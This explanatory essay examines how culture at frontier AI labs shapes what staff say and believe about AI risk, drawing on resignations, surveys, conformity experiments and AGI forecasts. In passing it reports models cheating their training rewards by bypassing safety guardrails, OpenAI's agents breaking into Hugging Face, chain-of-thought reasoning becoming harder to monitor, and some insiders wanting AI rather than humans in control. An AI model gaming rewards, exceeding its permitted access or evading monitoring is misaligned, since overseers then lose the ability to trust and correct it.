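# How organizational culture shapes what staff at frontier AI labs say and believe about AI risk

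## The labs, the people in them who discuss risk, and the evidence about what they think

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their employees disagree about how dangerous these models are. Some expect their companies to manage the technology without great harm, and others think it could kill everyone within a few years. Organizational culture consists of the beliefs and habits that colleagues share and the conduct that a workplace rewards or punishes. It affects which of these opinions staff voice, and over time it may affect which ones they hold. When this influence does harm, it is usually called groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for poor group decisions that come from the wish to agree. The word can be used to accuse lab staff of talking one another into alarm or, conversely,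 into continuing their work despite the risks.

### The companies and their teams

There is no official list of frontier labs. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, adds Microsoft AI to the usual five when it recruits lab staff for an anonymous survey.

The labs have grown quickly. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. It had roughly 940 staff at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the figures from the company's registration filing. Even if nobody left, more than four in five of the September staff joined after 2024, so an account of Anthropic's culture based on its early years describes a small minority of its current staff. OpenAI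 had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Tetley (2026), who relayed a Financial Times report based on two unnamed people. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI groups are part of much larger corporations, so companywide headcount is a poor guide to how many people work on frontier models.

Several labs aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Each lab defines AGI differently, so two employees who both expect it soon may expect different things. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It can fail without any malice in the system. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes the problem in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for passing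 tests. More capable models get better at collecting the reward by cheating, sometimes by bypassing safety guardrails. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. This definition excludes job losses and discrimination, so an employee can worry a great deal about AI and still put catastrophic risk near zero.

A safety team's job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of a model. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, gives a fair idea of the daily work. Tomek Korbak tried to find out why newer models had become harder to monitor through their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. He also dealt with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into the AI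 platform Hugging Face. Jasmine Wang co-led a program on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Mikita Balesni tested models for misalignment.

A capabilities team works to make models more capable, for instance through pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, or through reinforcement learning. It differs from a safety team more in purpose than in technique. Korbak wrote his doctorate on using reinforcement learning to align language models, and Mills names the same method as one of the main drivers of rising capability.

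### What a stated probability of catastrophe means

People in the field call their personal estimate of the chance of disaster "p(doom)". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that estimates of 10 or 20 percent are common and some are far higher. The report came out in September 2026, when the wider public discovered these numbers with some panic.

An engineer's stated probability of AI catastrophe is a degree of belief, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. If she answers "10 percent," she means roughly that catastrophe seems as likely to her as drawing the one black ball from an urn of ten. The figure also depends on what counts as a catastrophe, the date by which it would happen, and any condition the estimate assumes. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2035, a 20 percent chance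 of catastrophe if it does, and little danger otherwise. Her overall probability of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.2, or about 10 percent, but the same beliefs would lead her to answer 20 percent if a colleague asked how likely catastrophe is once AGI exists.

Survey wording also affects the answers. In a 2022 poll of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, but a 10 percent chance when the question specified humanity losing control of advanced AI (Fortune, 2026). The second outcome is one case of the first, so a consistent forecaster could not rate it more likely. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized a later poll in the same series and reported the complaint that speculative scenarios distract from harms AI already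 causes, including harms to privacy and labor rights.

The numbers are still useful for comparison. If someone's answer to the same question rises from 2 percent to 15 percent after a year at a lab, or falls by as much, something has changed, even if neither figure is a good forecast.

### Voiced views and held views

At a hypothetical meeting about whether a model is ready for release, the manager calls the remaining risk acceptable and two engineers say nothing. The first thinks the manager is wrong but has decided that objecting would achieve too little to justify the harm to her. The second had the same worry when he joined, but after a year of discussing it with colleagues, he now agrees with the manager. The minutes would not show this difference. A voiced view is what an employee says to colleagues, managers or the public, and a held view is what the employee believes, whether or not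 they say it. The first engineer's voiced view differs from her held view, while the second's views match because his held view has changed.

Researchers could detect staff who hide their disagreement by asking them the same question again where no manager can trace the answer, and seeing whether it changes. This would not detect staff whose beliefs changed after they joined, because they would give everyone the same answer. Researchers would need to know what these people believed before joining, and would then need some way to tell whether good arguments or just the people around them changed their minds. An engineer who has learned how a safety test works, for example, may have excellent reasons to worry less. Labs may also hire people who already lean one way, so similar people who never took a lab job would make a useful comparison. Protecting people who speak up helps those who hide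 their disagreement, but does not address changes in what staff believe.

Staff can also sound more worried about AI risk than they are. An unworried engineer has a reason to do this if her colleagues admire people who are alarmed.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. His post appears in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If he is right, press interviews understate the concern inside the labs. But what people say in private may also differ from what they believe. They may have known that Coxon was worried and adjusted what they said to him, and he is reporting their remarks from memory.

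### The kinds of evidence and their biases

Outsiders can't survey all of the companies' staff, so most of what they know comes from people who had some reason to talk. Resignations attract the most attention. Coxon told Axios for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he left two months before his equity would have vested, and he pointed out that he no longer gained anything by talking up Anthropic's valuation. That removes one motive for exaggeration, but selection is still a problem because people who leave publicly tend to be more worried than their colleagues, freer to go, or more willing to be in the news. The broadcaster KEYT described Coxon as relatively junior, which may also have limited what he could see.

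Some people who leave the labs promote proposals. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in The Atlantic that labs should run like nuclear plants, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). Such an essay is good evidence of its writer's views but weak evidence of what his former colleagues think. In February 2026, when OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team, Axios wrote in a newsletter that most people at these companies remained bullish about steering the technology without damage to society. This is a journalist's generalization from before the summer's security incidents, but it is a reason not to assume that people who leave are representative of staff.

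Dismissed employees have their own conduct to defend. OpenAI maintains that it fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns; they dispute this. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues write that the firings have left former colleagues afraid to speak, though they no longer work with those people. They also write that, until that week, staff could disagree openly and raise safety concerns. Three people whom OpenAI had just fired had little reason to say this in its favor, so the statement counts against the view that the company silenced its staff all along.

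Those who stay have reasons for caution, including money. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's stock-based pay rose by $1.9 billion and its cash pay by $510 million, according to EconoTimes. The company listed its shares that November, as Zvi noted in his AI newsletter *AI #195*, so staff with stock can now follow its price daily. Fear of dismissal is harder to gauge. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that skilled AI researchers are so scarce, and worth so many millions each, that a lab would hesitate to fire dozens of them at once. This argument is persuasive for a group of leading researchers but hardly applies to a junior engineer acting alone.

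Leaked or private messages are useful because their writers were not addressing the public. However, leakers choose which messages to release, and the wariest people write the least down. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries Wall Street Journal reporting, describes how OpenAI's security officers examined the three researchers' personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with an outside safety researcher to disappear. Employees who read that story will presumably write even less. Court records can reveal more, since a judge can compel a company to hand over documents and witnesses testify under oath. But these records exist only when somebody sues, and lawyers pick exhibits to win a legal claim, which is seldom about what ordinary staff believed.

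Open letters provide an exact text and often names, but they record agreement to a compromise wording, and how much a signature reveals depends on what the signer risked. Several current and former lab employees signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in 2024, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites in its discussion of whistleblowers. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 petition for an international means of slowing AI development, within days. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's language, so an OpenAI employee who signed was not necessarily defying the company. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signers at OpenAI, between 5 and 9 percent of the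 workforce, depending on how much of its planned hiring the company had completed. The rest may have disagreed, never seen the text, or preferred not to be on a list.

Anonymous staff surveys would be the best way to learn what staff believe, but few exist. AIWI's survey covers awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, disclosure channels and how companies evaluate a concern, so its results will be better evidence about why staff stay silent than about what they believe. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI screens out impostors through its recruitment routes and with trivial questions that only an insider could answer. Its website promises that it collects no metadata but also says that it monitors metadata on survey completion, which may well deter nervous employees who notice both statements.

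Labs can survey their own staff, but people may not be candid with whoever pays them. xAI's safety framework includes a plan to survey employees on their projections of AI progress, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes as helpful to risk culture. The company survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has sixteen questions on whistleblowing policies, but having a policy doesn't show whether employees are willing to use it.

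Surveys of the whole research field provide a baseline for comparison with lab staff. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers and concludes that they are not concerned about this threat. If lab staff are more worried than the wider field, the cause could be lab culture, hiring, or their access to unreleased models, which most academics lack.

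Posts by current employees correct for some of the bias in evidence from resignations, which comes only from people who chose to leave. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon while keeping his job. However, his seniority gives him more protection than most colleagues have, and alarm about AI risk does not go against accepted opinion at Anthropic. Mills notes that when Hubinger warned the same month that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, he was quoting an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. Such a post may express his candid view, loyalty to the company or both.

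Off-the-record interviews reach people who would never post publicly. In March 2024 TIME described a report, commissioned by the US government, whose authors passed on private worries from lab employees without naming them or their companies. Jeremie Harris of the firm Gladstone, who co-wrote the report, called the project a de facto clearing house for researchers who doubted that their organizations would avoid catastrophe. People without those doubts had no reason to contact him or his colleagues. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources for her November 2026 report that many employees no longer think the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted companies to stop training new models altogether. Some of her sources worked outside the two companies, which together employ roughly ten thousand people or more, so her claim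 about "many" employees rests on interviews with a small and unknown fraction of the staff.

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* retold an earlier report and noted that the employees were unnamed, but it added no evidence because it had no new sources inside the labs. Collections of testimony reflect the editor's bias as well as the speakers'. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* gathers six named cases and sixteen anonymous reports from AI and big technology firms. AIWI wants insiders to come forward, so it has an interest in stories where doing so did some good.

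### Outline of events, 2020 to 2026

| Year | Events |
|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | A group leaves OpenAI and founds Anthropic |
| 2022 | AI Impacts polls researchers on extinction risk; OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | May: scientists and lab leaders sign a statement on extinction risk. November: OpenAI's board removes Altman, and staff sign a letter for his return |
| 2024 | March: Gladstone relays lab employees' private worries. June: "A Right to Warn" |
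| 2025 | June: the California report discusses protection for AI whistleblowers |
| 2026 | February: OpenAI dismantles its mission alignment team. July: the Hugging Face attack; "Pacing the Frontier". September: Coxon resigns. October: news of Robinson's resignation; the dismissed OpenAI researchers' letter. November: Anthropic lists its shares; Mills reports fears about unreleased models |

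## Belief that AGI is near as a condition of belonging

An employee's estimate of catastrophic risk depends heavily on when she expects AGI. The engineer in the earlier example gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2035 and estimated the overall risk of catastrophe at about 10 percent. A colleague who shared her view of the dangers but gave AGI only a 5 percent chance by then would estimate the risk at about 1 percent. So a workplace that influences when its staff expect AGI also influences how much risk they see, even if nobody there discusses extinction.

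In a February 2026 session of the OpenAI Forum, OpenAI's chief futurist recalled starting out in reinforcement learning at Berkeley. He said that anyone who believes very general AI is possible soon can hardly help noticing how serious the risks would be, and he also called the opportunity enormous. The same belief can therefore alarm people and make them want to work at a lab.

### From forecast to norm

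A forecast about AGI can turn from something colleagues debate into a norm they expect one another to follow, even if nobody decides that it should. The process starts with who applies for a job. OpenAI's founders believed in 2015 that AGI was possible. Altman later recalled, in a blog post that TechSpot (2025) summarized, that few people cared at the time and that most of those who did expected the company to fail. He has an obvious reason to like this account, since it flatters him. Anyone who joined in those years had probably already accepted the founders' premise. A group can be unanimous without any pressure from colleagues if the doubters never applied.

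In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to try to build safe and beneficial AGI directly, but it set no date and called the timeline uncertain. An employee could accept the whole charter and not expect AGI until 2090. She would have more trouble accepting it if she thought AGI was impossible, because her employer existed to build it.

The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office for MIT Technology Review and found that the company tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to its charter, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020). Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, recited the charter "like scripture." The quoted passages don't explain how managers scored adherence, and the charter gives no date for AGI, so staff could adhere to it without believing that AGI is close. But the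 policy gave them a financial reason to use the charter's language, whatever they privately thought.

Hao (2020) also reported in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, mostly as a fun way to bond. Their estimates differed widely, and half the lab bet that it was likely within 15 years, or by about 2035. The other half presumably expected it later or would not call it likely, so doubt about an early date can hardly have made anyone an outsider at OpenAI in 2020. But the vote was about when AGI would arrive, so it would have been awkward for an employee who thought it never would.

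A later ritual left less room for disagreement. In November 2023, Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that OpenAI employees had chanted "feel the AGI," led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. A skeptic can answer 2070 in a poll and still take part, but during a chant she can only join in or stay quiet. The word "feel" also makes the belief a matter of sensibility, which is hard to argue with. Some of the people chanting may well have been joking.

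Staff who shared the belief in AGI that the chant expressed could still draw opposite conclusions about what to do. In *20th November 2023*, an entry on his link blog, Willison (2023) took the Atlantic article as strong support for the theory that Altman's removal that month came from deep disagreements inside OpenAI between people who favored speed and commercial products and people who favored safety research and caution.

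Companies can also describe ordinary progress as movement toward AGI. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI executives told employees in July 2024 that the company was at Level 1 of its classification scale but close to Level 2, "Reasoners." Level 2 systems would do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. Fortune noted that outsiders could not tell how close this put OpenAI to AGI. For staff, however, such a scale makes each new model a step toward a known endpoint, so anyone who doubts the endpoint has to dispute the scale before discussing the model.

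By this stage, an employee who doubts that AGI is near may have to explain why she works at the lab at all. Belief in AGI could become a condition of belonging in this way, but there is little evidence that labs enforce it. None of these accounts includes an employee who lost standing for expecting AGI late. Business Insider's *Here's how far we are from AGI* reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said at Davos in January 2024 that AGI "is not around the corner" and would take years, if not decades. His fame gave him more freedom than a new engineer would have, but his appointment shows that a frontier lab can operate without this norm.

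The vagueness of the term "AGI" also helps skeptics fit in. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, Hao recalled that people in the company's early days joked that every employee would define AGI differently. A skeptic could define it modestly and sound like everyone else. To that extent, the norm governs what staff say more than what they believe, and an outsider who hears all the staff talk about AGI learns little about what they expect.

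Growth has probably weakened the norm further. When Calvin French-Owen joined OpenAI in May 2024, it had a little over 1,000 people. A year later it had more than 3,000, and he had been there longer than about 70 percent of the staff. In *Reflections on OpenAI* (French-Owen, 2025), he wrote that goals and viewpoints varied with tenure and team. He thought the longest-serving staff were the most likely to see OpenAI as a research lab or a nonprofit meant to do good. Many people worked on safety, but he saw more attention to practical risks, such as abuse, self-harm and bioweapons, than to theoretical ones, such as a system that seeks power.

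French-Owen nonetheless took AGI for granted. He had spent his last months at OpenAI launching Codex, a coding product, and he described the path to AGI as a three-horse race among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He left on good terms and thought he might return, so he had little reason to look for faults. But he assumed AGI was coming rather than trying to persuade anyone of it, which is better evidence of a shared premise than a slogan would be.

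### Asch's lines and two kinds of influence

Conformity means changing what one says or believes to match a group. In the best-known experiments on it, run in the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch seated a volunteer among six to eight people secretly working for him and asked the group which of three lines matched a reference line in length. Everyone answered aloud, the volunteer after most of the others, and on certain trials the accomplices all gave the same wrong answer. Franzen and Mader report in *The power of social influence* (2023) that his 123 volunteers gave wrong answers on an average of 36.8 percent of these trials. Popular retellings tend to leave out that nearly two-thirds of the answers were still right.

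Asch found that when one other person in the room answered correctly, volunteers gave in about a quarter as often as they did against a unanimous group.

Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people on the campus of the University of Bern in 2021. Each volunteer sat with five accomplices, who gave wrong answers on six of the ten tasks. Volunteers erred on 33 percent of those six and almost never when the group was right. The researchers paid a randomly chosen half of the volunteers one Swiss franc for every correct answer, and the error rate in that half was 25 percent. An earlier analysis of 44 close replications, which mostly involved male American students, also found an average of 25 percent. Intelligence, self-esteem and the need for approval had no clear relationship with conformity, so a lab shouldn't assume that its staff's intelligence protects them from group pressure.

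Franzen and Mader then asked five yes-or-no political questions. When the accomplices said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72 percent of volunteers agreed, but when the accomplices said no, only 29 percent of volunteers said yes. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. Every volunteer heard a unanimous group answer yes or no, so the gap combines the group's influence in both directions, and nobody knows what the volunteers would have said alone. The gap therefore can't be compared directly with the figure for judgments about lines to show that opinions are just as easy to move.

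People go along with a group for at least two reasons. Normative influence is the wish to be accepted or to avoid a penalty, and informational influence is the use of other people's opinions as evidence about what is true. An engineer under normative influence tells her team that AGI is three years away because she doesn't want to look foolish or disloyal, without changing her own view. Under informational influence, she concludes that her colleagues probably know something, and changes what she believes as well as what she says.

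Asch's task mostly tested normative influence because volunteers could see the right answer for themselves, although some may have come to doubt their eyes. The effect of payment fits this explanation. Money could not improve the volunteers' eyesight, so those who answered correctly because of it had probably seen the right line all along.

Paying people to be right can make them conform more on hard questions. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment in which Baron and colleagues asked 90 people to identify figures they had seen earlier, alongside two accomplices who gave wrong answers. A $20 reward for the most accurate participants roughly halved conformity on easy tasks, to 15 percent, but raised it on difficult ones. In an online study by Bhanot and Williamson, 391 people answered trivia questions with the most popular answer on display, and they chose it more often when paid for being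 right. These results are not settled, because Baron's groups were small and other studies found that rewards reduced conformity. But they make sense if people who badly want to be right, and can't work out the answer themselves, look to the people around them.

When AGI will arrive is very hard to predict, and lab staff have strong reasons to want the right answer. Their colleagues may also have seen unreleased models. Informational influence is therefore probably common in labs, and the most conscientious employees might show the most of it. Secrecy probably adds to this. French-Owen could not tell anyone outside OpenAI in detail what he was working on, and an employee in that position has to check her view of AI progress mainly with the people who helped form it.

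A line test can't show how strong these effects are in a real workplace. The Bern volunteers were students among strangers, in a study that took about 40 minutes, with at most ten francs at stake for their answers. Employees know one another, may stay for years, and may have most of their wealth in company stock. They also chose their group, whereas the experimenters assigned the volunteers to theirs. Franzen and Mader don't know whether pressure would be stronger among friends or whether friends would find disagreement easier to accept.

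The experimenters also knew the length of the lines and had told the accomplices to give a wrong answer, so they could count each conforming answer as a mistake. Nobody can yet do this with a forecast for 2030. Lab colleagues mostly say what they think and may be right, so an employee who comes to agree with them could be learning something. The only way to find out whether they are right is to compare their forecasts with what happens.

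### The record of insiders' forecasts

Anthropic has published the most specific forecast. In a March 2025 announcement of its recommendations to the White House science office, it wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on its own for days or weeks. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, examined the claim in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* in November 2025. As far as he knew, no other AI company had an official date.

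He also found that Anthropic had expressed more confidence in some places than in others. The announcement credited the forecast to an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive, but he had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The submission itself contained the phrase "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027." A new employee who read only the announcement would have seen a more confident forecast than Amodei had put in writing.

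Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50 percent, and he put his own at around 6 percent. To make the forecast testable, he worked out what would have to happen first. Research engineers would work almost three times as fast with AI help by June 2026 and five times as fast by September. By December, AI would do nearly all of their work, and in February 2027 it would take over AI research and development as a whole. He would consider the forecast clearly wrong if no system could do these things by the start of July 2027.

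Greenblatt's main objection was that progress would have to be much faster than existing trends. METR measures the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that AI systems can complete half the time. On the trend he used, this length would reach 16 hours at the end of 2026. He thought that tasks inside a company were harder than METR's, and that engineers would be working only about 1.75 times as fast by then. He still thought that AI at least as capable as Anthropic had described was more likely than not within ten years. People almost anywhere else would consider an engineer with these views an alarmist, but at Anthropic that engineer would be a doubter.

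Since then, AI has advanced faster than his trend line. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, over half a year ahead of the extrapolation, though METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours. But in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, using its own models to make the ratings. The official date has not passed, but by Anthropic's own account people were still directing most of the work a few months before it, which does not suggest that AI was about to replace the company's engineers.

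In March 2025, Amodei expected AI to write 90 percent of code within three to six months. Greenblatt judged that this had not happened, though he found the question somewhat complicated. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. If Amodei's forecast applied to Anthropic's own code, he was wrong about the date by at least eight months, but anyone who had dismissed the idea altogether was more wrong.

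OpenAI's leaders have made claims that are harder to check. Time reported that Altman wrote in early 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it." That claim doesn't commit him to a date. Later that year, OpenAI announced a goal of automated AI research by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, who presented the goal, said the company might be quite wrong about the dates.

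| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | OpenAI staff poll | Half the lab: AGI likely within 15 years | Open until about 2035 |
| January 2024 | LeCun, Meta | AGI years, if not decades, away | Unsettled, partly because definitions differ |
| March 2025 | Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90 percent of code within three to six months | Missed; Anthropic reported over 80 percent of its own code in May 2026 |
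| March 2025 | Anthropic | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Open; Greenblatt's deadline is July 2027 |
| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI | Automated AI research by March 2028 (a goal) | Open |

Most of these forecasts come from leaders, and ordinary employees may not share them. Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic besides Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark who expected powerful AI so soon, though he thought many staff expected it only somewhat later.

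Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, contain some evidence from staff. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Greenblatt cites, employees estimated that the model made them 20 to 40 percent faster. They could easily have claimed more, since AI was probably writing most of the code they committed at the time. The cards also include surveys on whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and staff did not simply repeat the official timeline in those either.

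The modest survey answers are mild evidence against strong conformity, because employees who wanted to please a chief executive with a 2027 forecast had reason to give higher numbers. But a modest answer can also be convenient, because a lab has less to fear from releasing a model that can't do its researchers' jobs. The answers also concern a model's present abilities, so an employee could truthfully report a 30 percent speedup and still expect powerful AI within 18 months.

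Outside experts are not a neutral standard either. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. If lab staff expected faster progress than academics did, they may have had better information, so the difference alone does not show that they had talked one another into it. The least accurate forecast in the table overestimated progress, but it came from a chief executive, and the staff may never have believed it.

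### Why researchers who expect upheaval keep building

The journalist Jasmine Sun has asked researchers at frontier labs what they expect. She told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that she would talk with a researcher, sometimes a friend and sometimes a stranger, for an hour off the record about AI and its effects. One of her questions was what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs and doesn't think much about AI.

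Almost all of the people Sun interviewed said they had no idea, that it was a scary time, and that they didn't think many jobs would be left for such a person. She heard this from libertarians, leftists and people with no interest in politics, and from researchers who disagreed about AI itself. She came away believing that most people she knew in the industry expected mass job displacement within a few years. These answers are better evidence of a sincerely shared view than anything employees chant at a party, since they had no one to impress except her. But she didn't report how many interviews she did or break them down by company, and the conversations were private, so nobody can check how typical her subjects were.

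Sun found different reasons why they carry on. Some are optimistic about what AI will do for humanity. Others are techno-determinists, who think the technology will arrive whether or not they build it. Some want to secure their own future in case AI creates a "permanent underclass," the industry's slang for people whose labor has lost its value and who own no share of the new wealth. The last two motives depend on believing that AGI or something like it is coming soon. A researcher who expected it in 2090 would feel no hurry to secure their own position. For people with these motives, becoming more certain that AGI is near could be a reason to stay at a lab, even if it also made them more afraid.

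A few influential people care more about the future of AI than about the future of humans. One man at a conference workshop told Sun that he worried less about what would happen to humans than about whether "the monkeys", meaning people, would still be running things. He thought superintelligent AI was more deserving. Another told her on a walk that he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun does not think such views are common in the labs, but she worries that they make it harder to agree on safety policy, since some of the people discussing it don't care whether humans stay in control.

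Sun also said that "doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label. People apply it to anyone who wants to slow AI down, as if that person would also have vetoed the Industrial Revolution, while startups win admiration with slogans such as "Cheat on everything." People can say that AGI is close, and even that it will destroy most jobs, without losing face, but they risk the label if they add that it should be built more slowly. Sun thinks this mainly affects which careers young people choose, including whether they work on safety or capabilities. Technical safety research has suffered less, she said, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. Her account covers the wider Silicon Valley scene, and the stigma is presumably weaker at Anthropic, where alarm about AI is an accepted opinion.

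## How leaders' framing sets the range of views staff voice

Whether colleagues treat a worried employee as a doomer or as a sensible person depends partly on what the head of the company has said. A chief executive has a lot of control over which questions staff discuss at work, even though he can't dictate what several thousand people think. Suppose he opens a meeting by asking what the team has to fix before it releases a model in June. An engineer can answer with a long list of faults, and he may thank her. But if she thinks the company shouldn't release the model at all, she first has to reject the premise of his question in front of everyone.

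If he takes up her objection and the June date moves, her colleagues learn that the subject is open, but if he says something polite and goes on to the next item, they learn that it isn't. Promotions have the same effect more slowly, because the people he promotes go on to run meetings of their own. He never has to forbid anything, since most staff rarely meet him and guess what he wants from small signs. A cautious person will guess that he wants less argument than he does. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of groupthink research, describes Paul 't Hart's suggestion that the officials behind the Iran–Contra affair had engaged in "anticipatory compliance" with what they took to be Reagan's wishes.

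### Experiments on directive leaders

In an experiment published in 1977, Flowers gave teams of undergraduates a personnel crisis at a school to deal with. Flowers had trained some leaders to be directive, pushing for their own decision and for unanimity, and others to run an open discussion. Some teams were made up of people who knew one another and others of strangers, because Janis believed that groupthink required a close-knit group. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, report that the teams with open leaders suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members knew one another made no difference.

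Leana's 1985 experiment is more useful for understanding labs because it separated what people accepted in the group from what they thought. Teams of college students worked on a hypothetical business problem under either a directive leader or one who encouraged everyone to take part. Teams with directive leaders proposed and discussed fewer solutions, and when the leader announced a favorite early, they tended to go along with it. But Esser notes that members of these teams expressed less private agreement with the leader's solution. A leader who judged by the discussion would have overestimated how many people were persuaded.

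Leana also found that members of teams with no shared history censored themselves more than members of cohesive teams, which contradicts Janis's theory. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold in under two years, so many of its employees must barely know one another. If Leana's result applies to them, newcomers will be more guarded than the founding group was, even if the leaders behave as before.

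Most other experiments on leadership are consistent with these two. *Testing the groupthink model* found that groups whose leaders promoted their own solution discussed fewer facts, decided faster and showed more symptoms of groupthink. Fodor and Smith got a similar result in 1982 by choosing leaders who scored high on a measure of the need for power. Moorhead and Montanari found a partial exception when they watched business students compete in a management simulation. Leaders who promoted a solution discouraged dissent, but their teams considered more alternatives.

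Aldag and Fuller consider directive leadership the best-supported part of Janis's theory, but they point out that a leader who doesn't let people explore alternatives will, almost by definition, lead a group that explores few. They add that the experiments used only students, who made hypothetical or simulated decisions and had no careers at stake. The first criticism doesn't apply to Leana's finding about private disagreement, because the definition of a directive leader doesn't imply that people will privately disagree with him.

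Research on real governments helps with the second criticism. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) built on an earlier study of 19 Cold War crises and traced errors in handling information to five conditions, including the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership. Government decisions also show that leaders can change what people believe as well as what they say. McCauley reexamined six decisions usually blamed on groupthink and concluded that advisers in two of them, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation in Vietnam, had agreed in public without being convinced. In the other four, he concluded, they had come to believe in the decision. A student experiment is too short for beliefs to change much in this way, but an employee may listen to the same chief executive for years.

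### Leaders who ask for objections

Leaders can also widen the range of what people say. In *Making it safe*, Nembhard and Edmondson (2006) surveyed 1,440 staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units (NICUs) in the United States and Canada. They measured psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without disapproval or punishment, with statements such as "Members of this NICU are able to bring up problems and tough issues." Doctors felt safest, followed by nurses and then respiratory therapists, matching their order of status in the hospital.

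The researchers also measured how far the doctors in charge invited other people's views and showed that they valued them. They asked only the nurses and therapists about this, because doctors might rate themselves as more inviting than others would. In units with more inviting doctors, staff felt safer and the gap between doctors and everyone else was smaller. Differences in the doctors' behavior statistically accounted for about 55 percent of the variation in psychological safety among the units. Nembhard and Edmondson argue that inviting views is not enough, because if a leader asks for objections and then responds badly to them, people soon stop raising them.

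The study can't show that the doctors' behavior caused the difference, because staff who already felt safe may have given their doctors better ratings. Also, only 46 percent of the people contacted replied. Other research has found similar results. *Psychological Safety as a Mediator* cites a study of technology workers by Carmeli and colleagues, in which open and accessible leaders increased psychological safety, and staff then became more involved in creative work.

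A nurse who objects to a procedure shares the doctor's aim of keeping the baby alive, and nobody in the unit thinks it should close. Some employees at AI labs, however, do doubt whether their lab should stay open. A chief executive may welcome every complaint about a faulty safety test and still leave staff unable to say, "We should not be building this." Whether staff can say this is a good test of a lab's culture because the statement challenges the company's purpose as well as its methods. Each lab's leaders have made it hard to say, though for different reasons.

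### OpenAI

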